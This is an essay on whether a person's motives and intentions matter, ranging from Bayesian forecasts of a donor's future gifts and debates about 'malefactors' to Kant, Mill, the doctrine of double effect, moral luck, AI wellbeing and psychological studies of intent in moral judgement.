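P(gives later | gave today) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The forecast was also 0.45 before we saw the gift, because both were certain to give, so we can't use the gift to work out which one we have met. If we then learn her motive, the forecast moves to 0.8 or 0.1. Today's gift therefore screens off her motive from the number of nets the charity can buy today, but not from the number it can buy with her money later. A film of Alice clicking the button would improve the forecast only if we could infer her motive from it.

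We might not need to know anything about her mind, though, because an observer who looked up the court's records would make the same forecasts. Knowing the motive is more useful when the public facts are the same, for example if some people under court orders have come to care about malaria and others have not.

It becomes less useful as we see more of what she does freely. If Alice gives again after the order has ended, the probability that she cares rises to 0.4/0.45, or 89 per cent. If each later gift depends only on her motive, the chance of another one is then

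0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

After five voluntary gifts in a row, the forecast is just under 0.8, and learning that she cares would barely raise it. If she had been giving under the court order, the forecast would have stayed at 0.45 even after a hundred gifts.

### Referees and rules

People sometimes make motives irrelevant on purpose. *High-level actions don’t screen off intent* gives the example of a tournament arbiter who enforces the rules completely and accurately. In chess, a player who deliberately touches one of her pieces has to move it if she legally can. An arbiter who despises her and one who admires her will give the same ruling, so she doesn't have to worry about what the arbiter thinks of her.

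The post describes such arrangements as valuable but fragile. The arbiter's feelings can affect a ruling if the rules leave him some discretion, and a contemptuous look might stop a player from raising an objection. A computer program that enforces the rules has no feelings about the players, though we might still wonder about the motives of whoever wrote the rules.

According to the post, even a small hole in the rules ends the screening off. That is true if the probabilities must be exactly equal, but a small hole may have only a small effect. If an arbiter has discretion over one ruling in a hundred, knowing whom he dislikes can change our forecast of a typical ruling by at most one percentage point. It could change our forecast of the tournament result by much more if he can save his discretion for the final.

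One commenter compared the idea to a familiar defence of markets, that customers don't have to rely on the butcher's benevolence. The commenter thought nobody could make motives irrelevant consistently and on a large scale, and proposed asking in each case whether the benefits of doing so would outweigh the drawbacks. Scales and health inspections largely remove the need to consider the butcher's motives when judging the weight and safety of meat, but a customer who asks him which cut to buy still has some reason to care about them.

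### Acting on patterns of harm

When a member of a community does harm, the community often argues about what he meant to do. In *Enemies vs Malefactors*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) argues that it should pay less attention to his intentions and more to the pattern of harm.

His main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. After FTX collapsed, some people thought he had knowingly exploited the movement to improve his reputation while he enriched himself. Others thought he had tried to do good but had been reckless. Soares doubts that either account is entirely right. A person can exploit a community while telling himself that everything he does is justified, and he may sincerely be trying to live by the community's values. Soares accepts that spies and traitors exist, but he expects that most harmful people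 have no conscious plan to exploit anyone.

His tentative explanation is that our minds aren't very private. Other people are good at inferring our intentions from subtle signs, so someone who doesn't admit to himself that he is exploiting them has less to hide. The apology example relies on this too. If insincerity tends to show, people who have deceived themselves have an advantage over people who are only pretending.

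A commenter wondered why human beings would care so much about conscious malice if it is rare, since we should have evolved to be good at knowing who makes a bad ally. Someone replied that as some people evolved to get better at detecting bad intentions, others evolved to get better at hiding them by not having them consciously. This is possible, but neither commenter offered evidence for it. Soares has no data on how common conscious malice is, only his experience of a few communities. But his advice doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Even if half of all harmful people were consciously malicious, a community that waited for proof of malice would be defenceless against the other half.

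Soares suggests the word "malefactor" for someone with a pattern of ill effects, whatever their intent, and keeps "enemy" for someone with explicit ill intent. He would treat arguments about whether someone is malicious as recreation, unless there is documentary proof that the person is a spy or a traitor. He admits he doesn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without hurting a lot of innocent people. Several readers worried about witch-hunts, and one thought that applying such a label to people who are merely incompetent would sound malevolent. Another answered that anyone who took the argument seriously would worry more about witch-hunts, because well-meaning people start them and join in.

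The donor calculation gives Soares some support. Five voluntary gifts made it nearly pointless to ask about Alice's motive, and a long record of harm can make it just as pointless to ask why someone keeps hurting people. But the calculation depended on nothing changing between gifts, and a community that confronts a harmful member changes his circumstances.

### Telling someone to stop

Richard Korzekwa described such a case in the discussion of *Enemies vs Malefactors*. He used to race bicycles with a man who did some very unsporting things. Once, the man accepted a drink from a rider on another team, then threw the bottle into a ditch with half the water still in it. He received a severe penalty and nearly lost his place on the team. But the person deciding whether to remove him was so astonished that he talked to the man first, and it seemed the man had badly misunderstood the norms of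 the sport. He seemed truly sorry and behaved much better afterwards. His teammates also learned that a newcomer could get through most of a season without understanding what they expected of him.

The man's record would also fit a ruthless rider who understood the norms. Suppose that a confused rider offends again with probability 0.1 after someone has talked to him, and a ruthless one with probability 0.8. If we think the two are equally likely, the probability of another offence is 0.45, as it was for another gift from Alice. If he does offend again, the probability that he is ruthless rises to 0.89. A team that can tolerate one more stolen drink might reasonably talk to him and see what happens, but that risk would be much harder to justify with someone who might assault people.

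Jeff Kaufman gave two reasons for caring about intentions. A warning may be enough for someone who means well, while a community should probably expel someone who doesn't. We can also learn more from the failures of people who started with good intentions, because others in the community could make the same mistakes. Soares agreed.

Another commenter recommended telling a harmful person about the harm and watching how he responds. In principle, someone causing harm by accident will stop once he understands. The commenter recognised that an intelligent psychopath might respond just as an innocent person would, and that the warning could break a confidence or teach him to hide his behaviour better.

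A warning may not work on someone with good intentions, either. One commenter thought it among the saddest things about life that there may be nothing anyone can say to make a well-meaning person change. Another described a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them be more rational. Each time, the colleague fixed the problem and then found a new way to hurt people. That commenter thought everyone should tell such a person to stop altogether after about the third time.

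If a community is more lenient towards people who seem to mean well, its members also have an incentive to convince themselves that they mean well, whatever they are doing. This is an argument for Soares's advice, although the person who made it accepted that ignoring intentions altogether has drawbacks too.

### Algorithmic intent

Zack Davis wondered why Soares wanted a new word only for malice. We often care about what someone's behaviour seems designed to achieve, whether the result is good or bad and whatever he consciously thinks he is doing. Davis had earlier proposed calling this "algorithmic intent". Attributing it to someone means predicting how his behaviour will respond when somebody intervenes. If he stops making a mistake when we correct him, it was probably an honest one, but if the "mistake" continues despite correction and keeps steering events towards the same sort of result,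 it was probably algorithmically intentional.

Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one, and will normally fix the mistake as soon as we point it out. Davis contrasts this with a father who resolves to talk calmly to his teenage son but loses his temper and threatens him. The father may be sincerely ashamed, but if he tends to lose control just when talking calmly isn't getting him what he wants, the threats serve a purpose, unlike the arithmetic mistake. We can expect them to stop when the son gives in and to start again the next time he refuses.

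Benquo (2017), in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, made a similar point about advertising. A company can test many versions of an advertisement and keep whichever attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. Nobody has to intend to mislead anyone. But most of the claims the company could make are false, and nothing in its procedure favours the true ones, so it will end up making false claims. If a customer complains about one, the company may apologise and remove it, but if it keeps choosing advertisements the same way, we should expect another false claim before long.

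Benquo was replying to an essay by Soares, who called the expectation that others mean well a valuable public good and warned that attacking people's motives destroys it. A commenter told Benquo that accusations of bad faith are tempting because people can make them on very little evidence. When the commenter asked whether he had met the standard of evidence he demanded from others, Benquo admitted that he had not.

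Another objection to Davis's proposal was that it stretches the word "intent" too far. Pale skin helps people make vitamin D from weak sunlight, so the proposal seems to imply that a pale man intends to get more vitamin D, even if he has never heard of it. A defender replied that we should attribute algorithmic intent only where Dennett's intentional stance is useful, that is, where treating someone as pursuing a goal makes his behaviour easier to predict. Treating the man as pursuing vitamin D doesn't help us predict anything about his skin. This seems a good answer to the example, but the objector also worried that people would hear "intent" in its ordinary sense and think worse of someone than the evidence justifies. Davis hopes the word "algorithmic" will prevent this, which it may do in a careful essay but probably not in an angry argument.

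Inferring intent from results alone would also be a mistake. The popular slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" absurdly implies that if a cancer hospital cures two-thirds of its patients, its purpose is to cure only two-thirds of them. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a 2025 post named after the slogan's initials, agrees that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden one, but denies that this is the only possible explanation.

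Davis's emphasis on correction gives us a better way to judge the hospital. Given a more effective drug, a hospital that wants to cure people will cure more of them, whereas one aiming to cure only two-thirds would have to find some way to keep the rate down. With people, we also have to check whether their mistakes favour one outcome. A man with a bad memory may go on missing appointments however often his friends complain. If he misses parties as often as dental appointments, he isn't aiming at anything, but if he misses only dental appointments, he may be trying to avoid the dentist.

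### Conscious motives and other inner causes

Once we know how much money Alice gave for bed nets, nothing in her mind, conscious or unconscious, can further help us predict how many nets it will buy. *High-level actions don't screen off intent* denies that most actions are like this. Its claim includes unconscious motives, since Alice is unaware of most of what makes her apology sound sincere.

Soares makes the narrower claim that a community deciding how to protect itself can mostly ignore whether the malice was conscious. He doesn't say it can ignore the malefactor's mind altogether, and he even has a name, "maleficence", for the state of mind of someone who does this kind of harm. He could therefore accept everything in the apology example. Davis and Benquo largely agree with him about what to look for, and differ mostly in being willing to call it intent.

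Korzekwa and Soares disagree about conscious states, not just about words. The cyclist could have told anyone who asked what he believed about the norms, and that belief affected whether talking to him would work. Whether a harmful person knows what he is doing can matter in a similar way. Someone who has deceived himself may angrily reject a warning as unfair, which at least makes his position clear, whereas someone who has been knowingly exploiting people can apologise, agree to every safeguard and wait until nobody is watching.

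## Whether motives bear on right, wrong and blame

Suppose we knew everything Alice would do with her money. Knowing why she gave to the bed-net charity couldn't then improve our forecasts, but many people would still think less of her if she gave only to impress her friends. Few of them would say she ought to have kept the money. Philosophers distinguish at least four questions about such cases: whether an act is permissible, whether it earns the agent credit, whether the agent is to blame, and what other people owe the agent. A motive may matter to only some of these questions.

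### Credit for doing the right thing

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because honesty is good for business. Kant accepts that the shopkeeper does what duty requires but denies that his honesty has any moral worth, because he doesn't act from duty. He says the same about a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thinks this man deserves praise and encouragement, but that his help first acquires moral worth when grief has deadened his sympathy and he still helps because he ought to.

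Kant worries partly that these other motives lead to the right act only by luck. The shopkeeper will be honest only as long as it pays. Sympathy can go wrong too. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman imagines someone who sees a stranger struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and feels moved to help, though the stranger may be stealing art.

Duty has its own drawbacks as a motive. In Michael Stocker's example, a hospital patient is delighted by a friend's visit until he learns that the friend came purely out of duty. A less strict view would credit anyone who acts for the reasons that make the act right. The visitor could then earn credit for coming because he wants to cheer up his friend, and a shopkeeper could earn it for being honest because he doesn't want to cheat a child. The tyrant in Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts* would not earn it, because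 he spares an innocent man from torture only for the publicity.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, also separated the act from the person. Critics complained that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on happiness, expect people always to think of the general good. Mill replied that these critics confused the rule of action with the motive for following it. A man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. Mill held that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it matters a lot to the worth of the agent.

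A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected to Mill with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and who pulls him out to torture him. It seems odd to call that rescue morally right. Mill answered in a footnote that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention (what the agent wills to do) and not on the motive (the feeling that makes him will it). The tyrant's rescue is only the first step in the torture he intends.

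This answer depends on where the act ends. Pulling a man out of the sea saves his life, and it is the first step of a torture only because of what the tyrant plans to do next. If he had changed his mind on the beach, he would have made the same movements during the rescue and tortured nobody. Mill excluded motives from the morality of acts but included intentions.

We can't learn from a record of the shopkeeper's prices whether he deserves credit. We would learn much more if we also knew everything he would do in other situations, including what he would charge a tourist who would never come back or compare prices. But a man who cares about his customers and a man who is honest from habit could in principle charge the same in every situation, and many people would want to give the first man more credit. Kant thought that even the agent can never be certain of his own motive, because what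 looks to him like duty may secretly be self-interest.

### Two bombers and the same deaths

Under the doctrine of double effect, what people may do depends partly on what they intend. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, states roughly that we may cause a bad outcome in order to cause a good one if and only if the good is in proportion to the bad and we don't intend the bad outcome as our means. The name comes from Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that he used this idea to argue that people may defend themselves even by lethal means, if the attacker's death is an unintended side effect.

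The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual example. A terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die.

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) gives two pilots with different aims the same mission. Both fight on the just side and bomb the same military facility, which stands next to a children's hospital. One wants to destroy the facility. The other bombs it only because the explosion will be large enough to destroy the hospital, and he hopes the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Both bombings do the same damage and kill the same children. According to the doctrine of double effect, the first pilot may be acting permissibly, but the second is not.

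Thomson thinks this can't be right. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a place with both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be very strange to reply that it depends on which one he would be trying to destroy. To decide what to do, the pilot should consider the factory, the children and the war, not what his intention would be in dropping the bombs.

Thomson also describes Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, meaning to give it to her, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, since his wife needs it to live. She concludes that the intention with which someone would do a thing is irrelevant to whether he may do it.

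Thomson suspects that people resist this because they confuse doing wrong with being at fault. Either can occur without the other. If a villain injects a driver with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, and the driver tries to run you down, the driver isn't at fault, though nobody would say he is permitted to kill you. Alfred, by contrast, is gravely at fault for doing something he is permitted to do. Thomson later made the same point about a doctor who hates her patient and relishes the thought of his death as she gives him a fatal but permissible dose of painkiller. The doctor has a bad motive, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty.

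### Why intention seems to matter

T. M. Scanlon, in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (by Scanlon and Dancy), agrees with most of this but tries to explain the mistake more fully. He points out that we use moral principles in two ways. Before we act, we use them to decide which considerations should count for or against a choice. Afterwards, we can use the same principles to criticise how someone reasoned.

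Suppose that I break a promise because I can make more money by doing something else. The act was wrong because I had promised, though looking back, you might say that I was wrong to treat the profit as a good enough reason. If I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't take the money, you would have reminded me of the promise rather than telling me that I would be aiming at my own benefit.

Scanlon treats terror bombing in the same way. In war, the relevant principle permits deadly force only for a military objective, with adequate care to avoid civilian casualties and with expected casualties in proportion to the objective. Killing civilians isn't such an objective, even if it would shorten the war. A raid on a hospital with no factory nearby is wrong because nothing justifies it. Its wrongness doesn't depend on the terror bomber's reasoning, though he does reason badly in taking the terror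 he will cause as a justification. A raid justified by the factory it destroys remains permissible even when the deaths also demoralise the enemy.

The same approach explains a case about failing to help. A motorist hears on the radio that a van carrying medicine has stalled on a nearby road. He could easily restart it, and without the medicine a patient will die. Five other people need transplants, and the patient's death would provide the organs. Most people think the motorist must restart the van, but that he may let the patient die if he has to choose between that van and another carrying medicine to five people. Scanlon's explanation is that the need to rescue five others counts as an exception to the duty to save the patient, whereas other people's need for the patient's organs doesn't. This explanation doesn't rely on the idea that the motorist would intend the death only in the transplant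 case.

He accepts that intentions can matter. If a close friend secretly plans to run for the same post as me, it would be wrong for her to let me go on telling her my election strategy. Her intention matters because I am confiding in her on the understanding that she has no such plan. The wrong is in letting me continue on that false basis, so her intention has only derivative importance.

### Defences of double effect

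McMahan thinks the question about looking inward relies on a misleading picture of the person asking. Someone who sincerely wants to know whether she may act usually hasn't yet formed an intention, so she has none to examine. A terror bomber who already has his reason may be asking whether it is permissible to drop the bombs for that reason, and a defender of double effect can sensibly answer no.

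McMahan deals with Alfred similarly. He holds that Alfred may give his wife the stuff, but not with the intention of killing her. But while Alfred believes it is poison, he has no acceptable reason to give it to her. McMahan replies that this difficulty comes from the false belief and would arise for a loving husband too. If a husband who wants his wife to live has good reason to think the only cure is a poison, giving it to her is permissible in light of the facts but not in light of his evidence. This reply is fair, but it makes the case a poor test for either side.

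Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to alternatives an agent can choose between, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers with the case of someone who could save a stranger by making a trivial sacrifice but cares nothing for her and would gain nothing by it. Her need is the only reason to save her. If he can't choose to see it as a reason, it seems he can't choose to save her, and Scanlon's view would absurdly imply that it is permissible for him to let her die. Scanlon could reply that a competent agent still has the option of saving her, whatever he thinks of the reasons for it. McMahan allows that he may have misunderstood the view.

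Opponents of the doctrine also ask what complaint the victims would have. Frances Kamm argues that a pilot's bad reason for bombing people does not by itself give them a right not to be bombed. McMahan responds with a strange case. You could save a man from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. But his organs could save several other people, and the murderer might damage them. You shoot the man yourself at the moment he would have died, breaking your bones anyway. He is no worse off, yet most people feel that he has a right not to be killed by you. If he does, a person can have a right against being killed in one way rather than another, even when it makes no difference to what happens to him. This weakens Kamm's reason for denying a right against intended harm in particular, though it doesn't prove that there is such a right.

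Cases in which a trolley is about to run over five people provide evidence for both sides. Many people would divert the trolley onto a branch line where it will kill one person, but wouldn't push a large man in front of it. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference, because only the large man's death is a means of saving the five. Thomson added a loop of track from the branch back to the five, so that diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits the one person and stops. She thinks we may still divert it, and that a bit of extra track can hardly matter. McMahan doesn't share this intuition. He thinks that if the bystander diverts the trolley and then finds she can free the person on the branch, she must surely free him, though the five will die. In that case, it is hard to see why she was allowed to send the trolley towards him.

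A more moderate version of the doctrine avoids some of these disputes. *Degrees of Double Effect* (Wedgwood, 2009) argues that, other things being equal, it is worse to carry out an intention to cause a bad consequence than to cause it while only foreseeing it, but does not treat intended harm as absolutely forbidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the children's deaths count 10 against a raid if the pilot only foresees them and 15 if he intends them. If the military benefit counts 12 in favour, only the tactical bomber, who doesn't intend the deaths, may fly. If it counts 20, both pilots may. Thomson and Scanlon would give the deaths the same number for both pilots.

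Wedgwood argues that their objections all rest on misinterpretations of the doctrine. Karol Wołk similarly thinks that Scanlon's later criticism applies only to a strict version in which intention alone settles whether an act is permissible. But Wedgwood also needs something like McMahan's reply, because when the benefit counts 12, the pilot who asks for advice will still hear that the answer depends on what he intends.

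Even if the terror bomber acts impermissibly, it may be permissible for others to send him. McMahan imagines a commander who has correctly concluded that the raid is justified. He has one pilot with acceptable intentions who would probably miss, and a very accurate one who would be trying to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second, because preventing harm is much more important than keeping other people's intentions pure. On this view the pilot acts wrongly, but others may still hope that he flies the mission. Someone who finds this hard to accept will probably prefer Thomson's view that the pilot is at fault but the raid is permissible.

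If Thomson is right, we can judge the raid without knowing the pilot's intention, as long as we know what he would bomb and what would follow. If McMahan or Wedgwood is right, we need to know his intention too, though it would often show in his complete behaviour, including what he would do in other circumstances. If the children were evacuated the night before, the tactical bomber would be relieved and fly as planned, whereas the terror bomber would have no reason to go unless he could find out where they had been taken.

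### Blame and quality of will

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how people feel when others treat them well or badly. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt would normally make you feel a kind of resentment that the accident would not. Strawson thinks that resentment, gratitude and similar feelings respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions. Philosophers now call this attitude the quality of a person's will.

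This explains why there are two kinds of excuse. Someone who says "He didn't see your hand" admits that he hurt you but denies that he showed you any ill will. Someone who says "He is only two" or "He is out of his mind" is asking you to stop regarding him, at least for now, as a person from whom you can demand consideration. You might restrain him or look after him instead. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) gives blame a related role, as a response to the meaning of an act, which depends on the agent's reasons even when they make no difference to whether the act was permissible.

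Strawson's view has plausible implications for most accidents and failed attempts. You would have no reason to resent the drugged driver once you understood what had happened to him. Alfred tries to murder his wife but cures her instead, and she would have every reason to resent him if she found out. If Thomson is right that it is permissible for him to give her the cure, people can deserve blame for permissible acts.

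Forgetting is a harder case. In an example of George Sher's, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a quarrel there and forgets about the dog for hours. Many people would blame her, although she never wanted to hurt the dog and may love it very much. Her forgetting need not show indifference, since people sometimes forget things they care about deeply. If we count every such lapse as a bad quality of will, the phrase no longer refers to anything in Alessandra's attitude to her dog. The alternative is to accept that she is less to blame than we are inclined to think.

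### Moral luck

Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a lorry driver who negligently failed to have his brakes checked. A child runs into the road and he can't stop in time. Another driver could be just as negligent and get home safely because no child runs out. Both showed the same disregard for other people's safety, so Strawson's account seems to imply that they are equally to blame. Yet the first driver would blame himself far more, and so would other people.

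Nagel finds this troubling because we also believe that people aren't to blame for what they can't control. If a bird flies into the path of a would-be murderer's bullet, it's hard to see why he should be less to blame. Luck also affects our circumstances and our characters. Nagel imagines a man who became an officer in a concentration camp but would have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man leads a quiet life in Argentina, but would have become such an officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. Nagel fears that if we excused people for everything they didn't control, we would have almost nothing left to judge, and he doesn't think the problem has a satisfying solution.

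Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things he is to blame for. The driver who killed the child is to blame for a death as well as for neglecting his brakes, but he is no worse than the other driver. This distinction fits Strawson's view and explains part of our reaction. We may also suspect that a driver who hit someone was more careless than one who didn't. That suspicion is reasonable when we don't know how careless either was, but it is irrelevant in Nagel's case, where both drivers were equally careless.

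Zimmerman's proposal is less appealing when applied to the man in Argentina. If he would freely have done what the officer did, Zimmerman is willing to call him just as blameworthy, although there is nothing he is to blame for. If this is correct, we would all be blameworthy because of whatever wrongs we would freely do in situations we are lucky enough never to meet. Most people will want to reserve blame for ill will that someone has shown. They can still admit that the man has a dangerous character, which is a good reason not to put him in charge of prisoners.

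A single observed act often doesn't show whether the man who stepped on your hand was clumsy or contemptuous. His complete behaviour, meaning what he would do in every possible situation, would show whether he would have stepped elsewhere if he had noticed your hand. If caring about people consists in how one would treat them, an observer who knew his complete behaviour and which situations had actually occurred would know everything relevant to blaming him. Someone who thinks caring is an inner state distinct from the treatment will disagree. She could imagine a man who despises you but pretends to care in every possible situation, and she might think you would be right to resent him even though he would never harm you.

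### What others owe the agent

The pilot's victims and Alfred's wife can all be harmed, and nobody doubts that we owe them something. Whether the same is true of other agents is an open question. On one influential theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If that is right, anything with real desires can be better or worse off, and what it wants matters in itself, even to people who have no interest in predicting its behaviour.

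Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini apply this idea to AI in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They discuss language agents, which are programs that combine a large language model with a memory and a way of making plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town, where one of them set out to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited others and decorated a café. Their argument has roughly this form:

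1. On several leading theories of well-being, including the one about getting what one wants, anything with desires can be better or worse off.
2. On several leading theories of desire, some language agents have desires. They store goals that guide their plans, they are disposed to act on those goals, and we can predict them by treating them as wanting things.
3. So we should take seriously the possibility that some language agents can be better or worse off.

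If they are right, ruining the party could be bad for the agent that planned it, not only for a researcher who wanted it to happen.

Many philosophers would object to the first step because they think nothing can be good or bad for a being without conscious experiences. On this view, a language agent might have desires in whatever sense we need to predict its behaviour, but frustrating those desires would matter no more than a thermostat's failure to heat a room. A defender of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument can reply that events we never experience seem able to harm us. If a woman wants her husband to be faithful and he secretly isn't, many people think her life is going worse than she believes. But she is conscious, so the example doesn't show that a being with no experiences could be harmed this way. The objection remains strong, and it is an open question whether anything can be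 good or bad for a system whose consciousness is in doubt.

This question is a particular problem for a black-box view. Someone who thinks well-being requires consciousness will usually deny that behaviour alone can settle whether a system is conscious. Even if desires are enough for well-being, we need to know what they are. The complete behaviour of Armstrong and Mindermann's tea-drinker doesn't settle whether she loves tea, so it doesn't settle whether bringing her a cup would do her any good. Dennett could reply that if she reliably behaves like a rational person who loves tea, then she does love it. Anyone unconvinced by that reply will want to know what is going on inside her before deciding whether tea would do her good.

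## How much weight people and courts give to intention

Thomson thinks that people who let a pilot's intention decide whether he may drop his bombs confuse wrongdoing with fault. Psychologists can measure how much weight people give to intention, whether or not Thomson is right. Lawmakers have had to decide how much weight courts should give it, and have sometimes decided that courts should ignore it.

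### Jenny and the hot metal

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) asked people to judge characters in short stories. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. The study used eight such stories, each in eight versions. Each participant read one version of every story and answered the same question about all eight on a seven-point scale. A separate group of 160 people was assigned to each question.

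The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained. The rest comes from random error and interactions between the factors.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

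Whether anyone was burned hardly affected how wrong people thought Jenny's behaviour was, but it substantially affected how much they wanted to blame or punish her. This fits the common reaction to Nagel's two lorry drivers and Massachusetts law as Cushman describes it. A drunk driver who hit a tree there could expect a $250 fine, while one who hit and killed a child faced at least two and a half years in prison.

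The answers about permissibility seem to count against Thomson. The effects of belief and desire mostly added together, so people rated Jenny's act as less permissible if she wanted the burn, even when she expected it anyway. But Thomson could say that this is the confusion she described, and a single scale from "permissible" to "forbidden" can't show whether she is right. The story is also a poor test of double effect, because Jenny has no good reason to go on welding if she expects to burn someone. It would be better to describe McMahan's two pilots and ask separately whether each raid is permissible and whether each pilot is at fault.

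In a further experiment, Cushman changed the versions in which Jenny doesn't burn her partner. The partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned by that. If Jenny was trying to burn her partner, her attempt is the same as before and still fails. Yet people blamed her markedly less than when nobody was burned, and wanted to punish her less too. They rated what she did as only slightly less wrong.

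It is hard to think of a principle that would justify this. Cushman's explanation is that we judge people by two separate processes. In one, we start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, we start from an action and consider the agent's state of mind. When the partner is burned by the other piece of metal, the first process inclines us to let Jenny off because she didn't cause the harm. When there is no harm, that process isn't triggered, so we focus entirely on her bad intention.

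Outcomes may also affect blame by changing what people believe about the agent. *Mental states*, a review of this research (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), describes a study that traces the effect of severe harm to two sources. People infer from a worse result that the agent was more careless. They also punish him more even after the researchers control for how careless they think he was, and only in this second case are they holding luck against him.

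### Intended harm looks larger

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske told some people that harms were intended and others that the same harms were unintended. People judged the intended harms to be worse, both in their general impressions and when they estimated the harm in money, even when they were paid to be accurate.

Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from seeing intentional harms as worse than accidental ones. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people with no legal training rated how harmful actions were on a nine-point scale. All three groups rated intentional harms as more harmful than accidental ones, even though the two kinds were matched for severity. The gap was, if anything, wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harms lower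 than the untrained group did and intentional harms about the same.

People feel more pain from a shock they believe to be deliberate, so an intended harm may often be larger, but that can't explain why people would overestimate a sum of money. The finding is awkward for anyone who claims to judge acts only by their consequences, because their dislike of the intention may already have influenced their estimate of the consequences. It is also a reason to worry that we spend too much on preventing deliberate harms and too little on preventing accidents that do as much damage.

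### Disrupting judgements about attempted harm

Brain scans had linked the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, to thinking about other people's beliefs. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, tested whether moral judgement depends on this region. They disrupted it with magnetic pulses, for 25 minutes before participants judged a set of stories in one experiment and in half-second bursts during the judgements in another. Compared with people who received the pulses at a nearby site, these participants rated failed attempts to harm someone as more permissible.

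The change was modest. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the stimulation biased people's judgements without completely reversing them. The samples were also very small. One experiment had eight participants, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*.

Later studies only partly support the finding. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, passed a weak electric current through the same region on both sides of the head. When the current made the right side less active and the left side more active, participants again judged attempted harms as more permissible. But Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, describe another study in which stimulation changed judgements of accidental harms but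 not of attempted ones.

In Leloup and colleagues' own two experiments, stimulation also changed only judgements of accidental harms, but in opposite directions. A weaker current made people judge accidents slightly more harshly, though this result was only marginally significant, and a stronger current of the same kind made them more lenient. Leloup and colleagues asked about blame and punishment instead of permissibility, and they suggest that the region may have more than one role in moral judgement. They may be right, but we might also see this pattern if some of the results were due to chance. Together, the studies are fair evidence that the region is involved in how we weigh other people's states of mind, but not enough to establish what it does.

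Even if every study had agreed, they wouldn't show whether attempted murder is wrong. Similarly, disrupting the parts of the brain we use for arithmetic would change people's answers to sums but not the correct answers.

### Ten societies

Most of this research used participants from rich Western countries. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. The stories were about someone hitting another person, poisoning a well, taking a bag or breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person did it deliberately or had a motive, while in others the person did it by accident or had a reason not to do it.

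Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale by about 5. For example, it would raise an even chance of the harsher judgement to 83 per cent. The odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft but only 1.5 for the food taboo.

The weight people gave to intent also varied widely between societies. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba of Namibia and on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, it had no significant overall effect. In some stories, including the one about the poisoned well, people in Los Angeles gave intent a lot of weight while people in several other places gave it little or none.

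But no society ignored people's reasons entirely. Participants in every society, including Yasawa, were more lenient towards someone who hit another person in self-defence, or to get past him to a bucket of water and put out a fire. They did not accept the excuse that the attacker had different moral beliefs and thought it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up.

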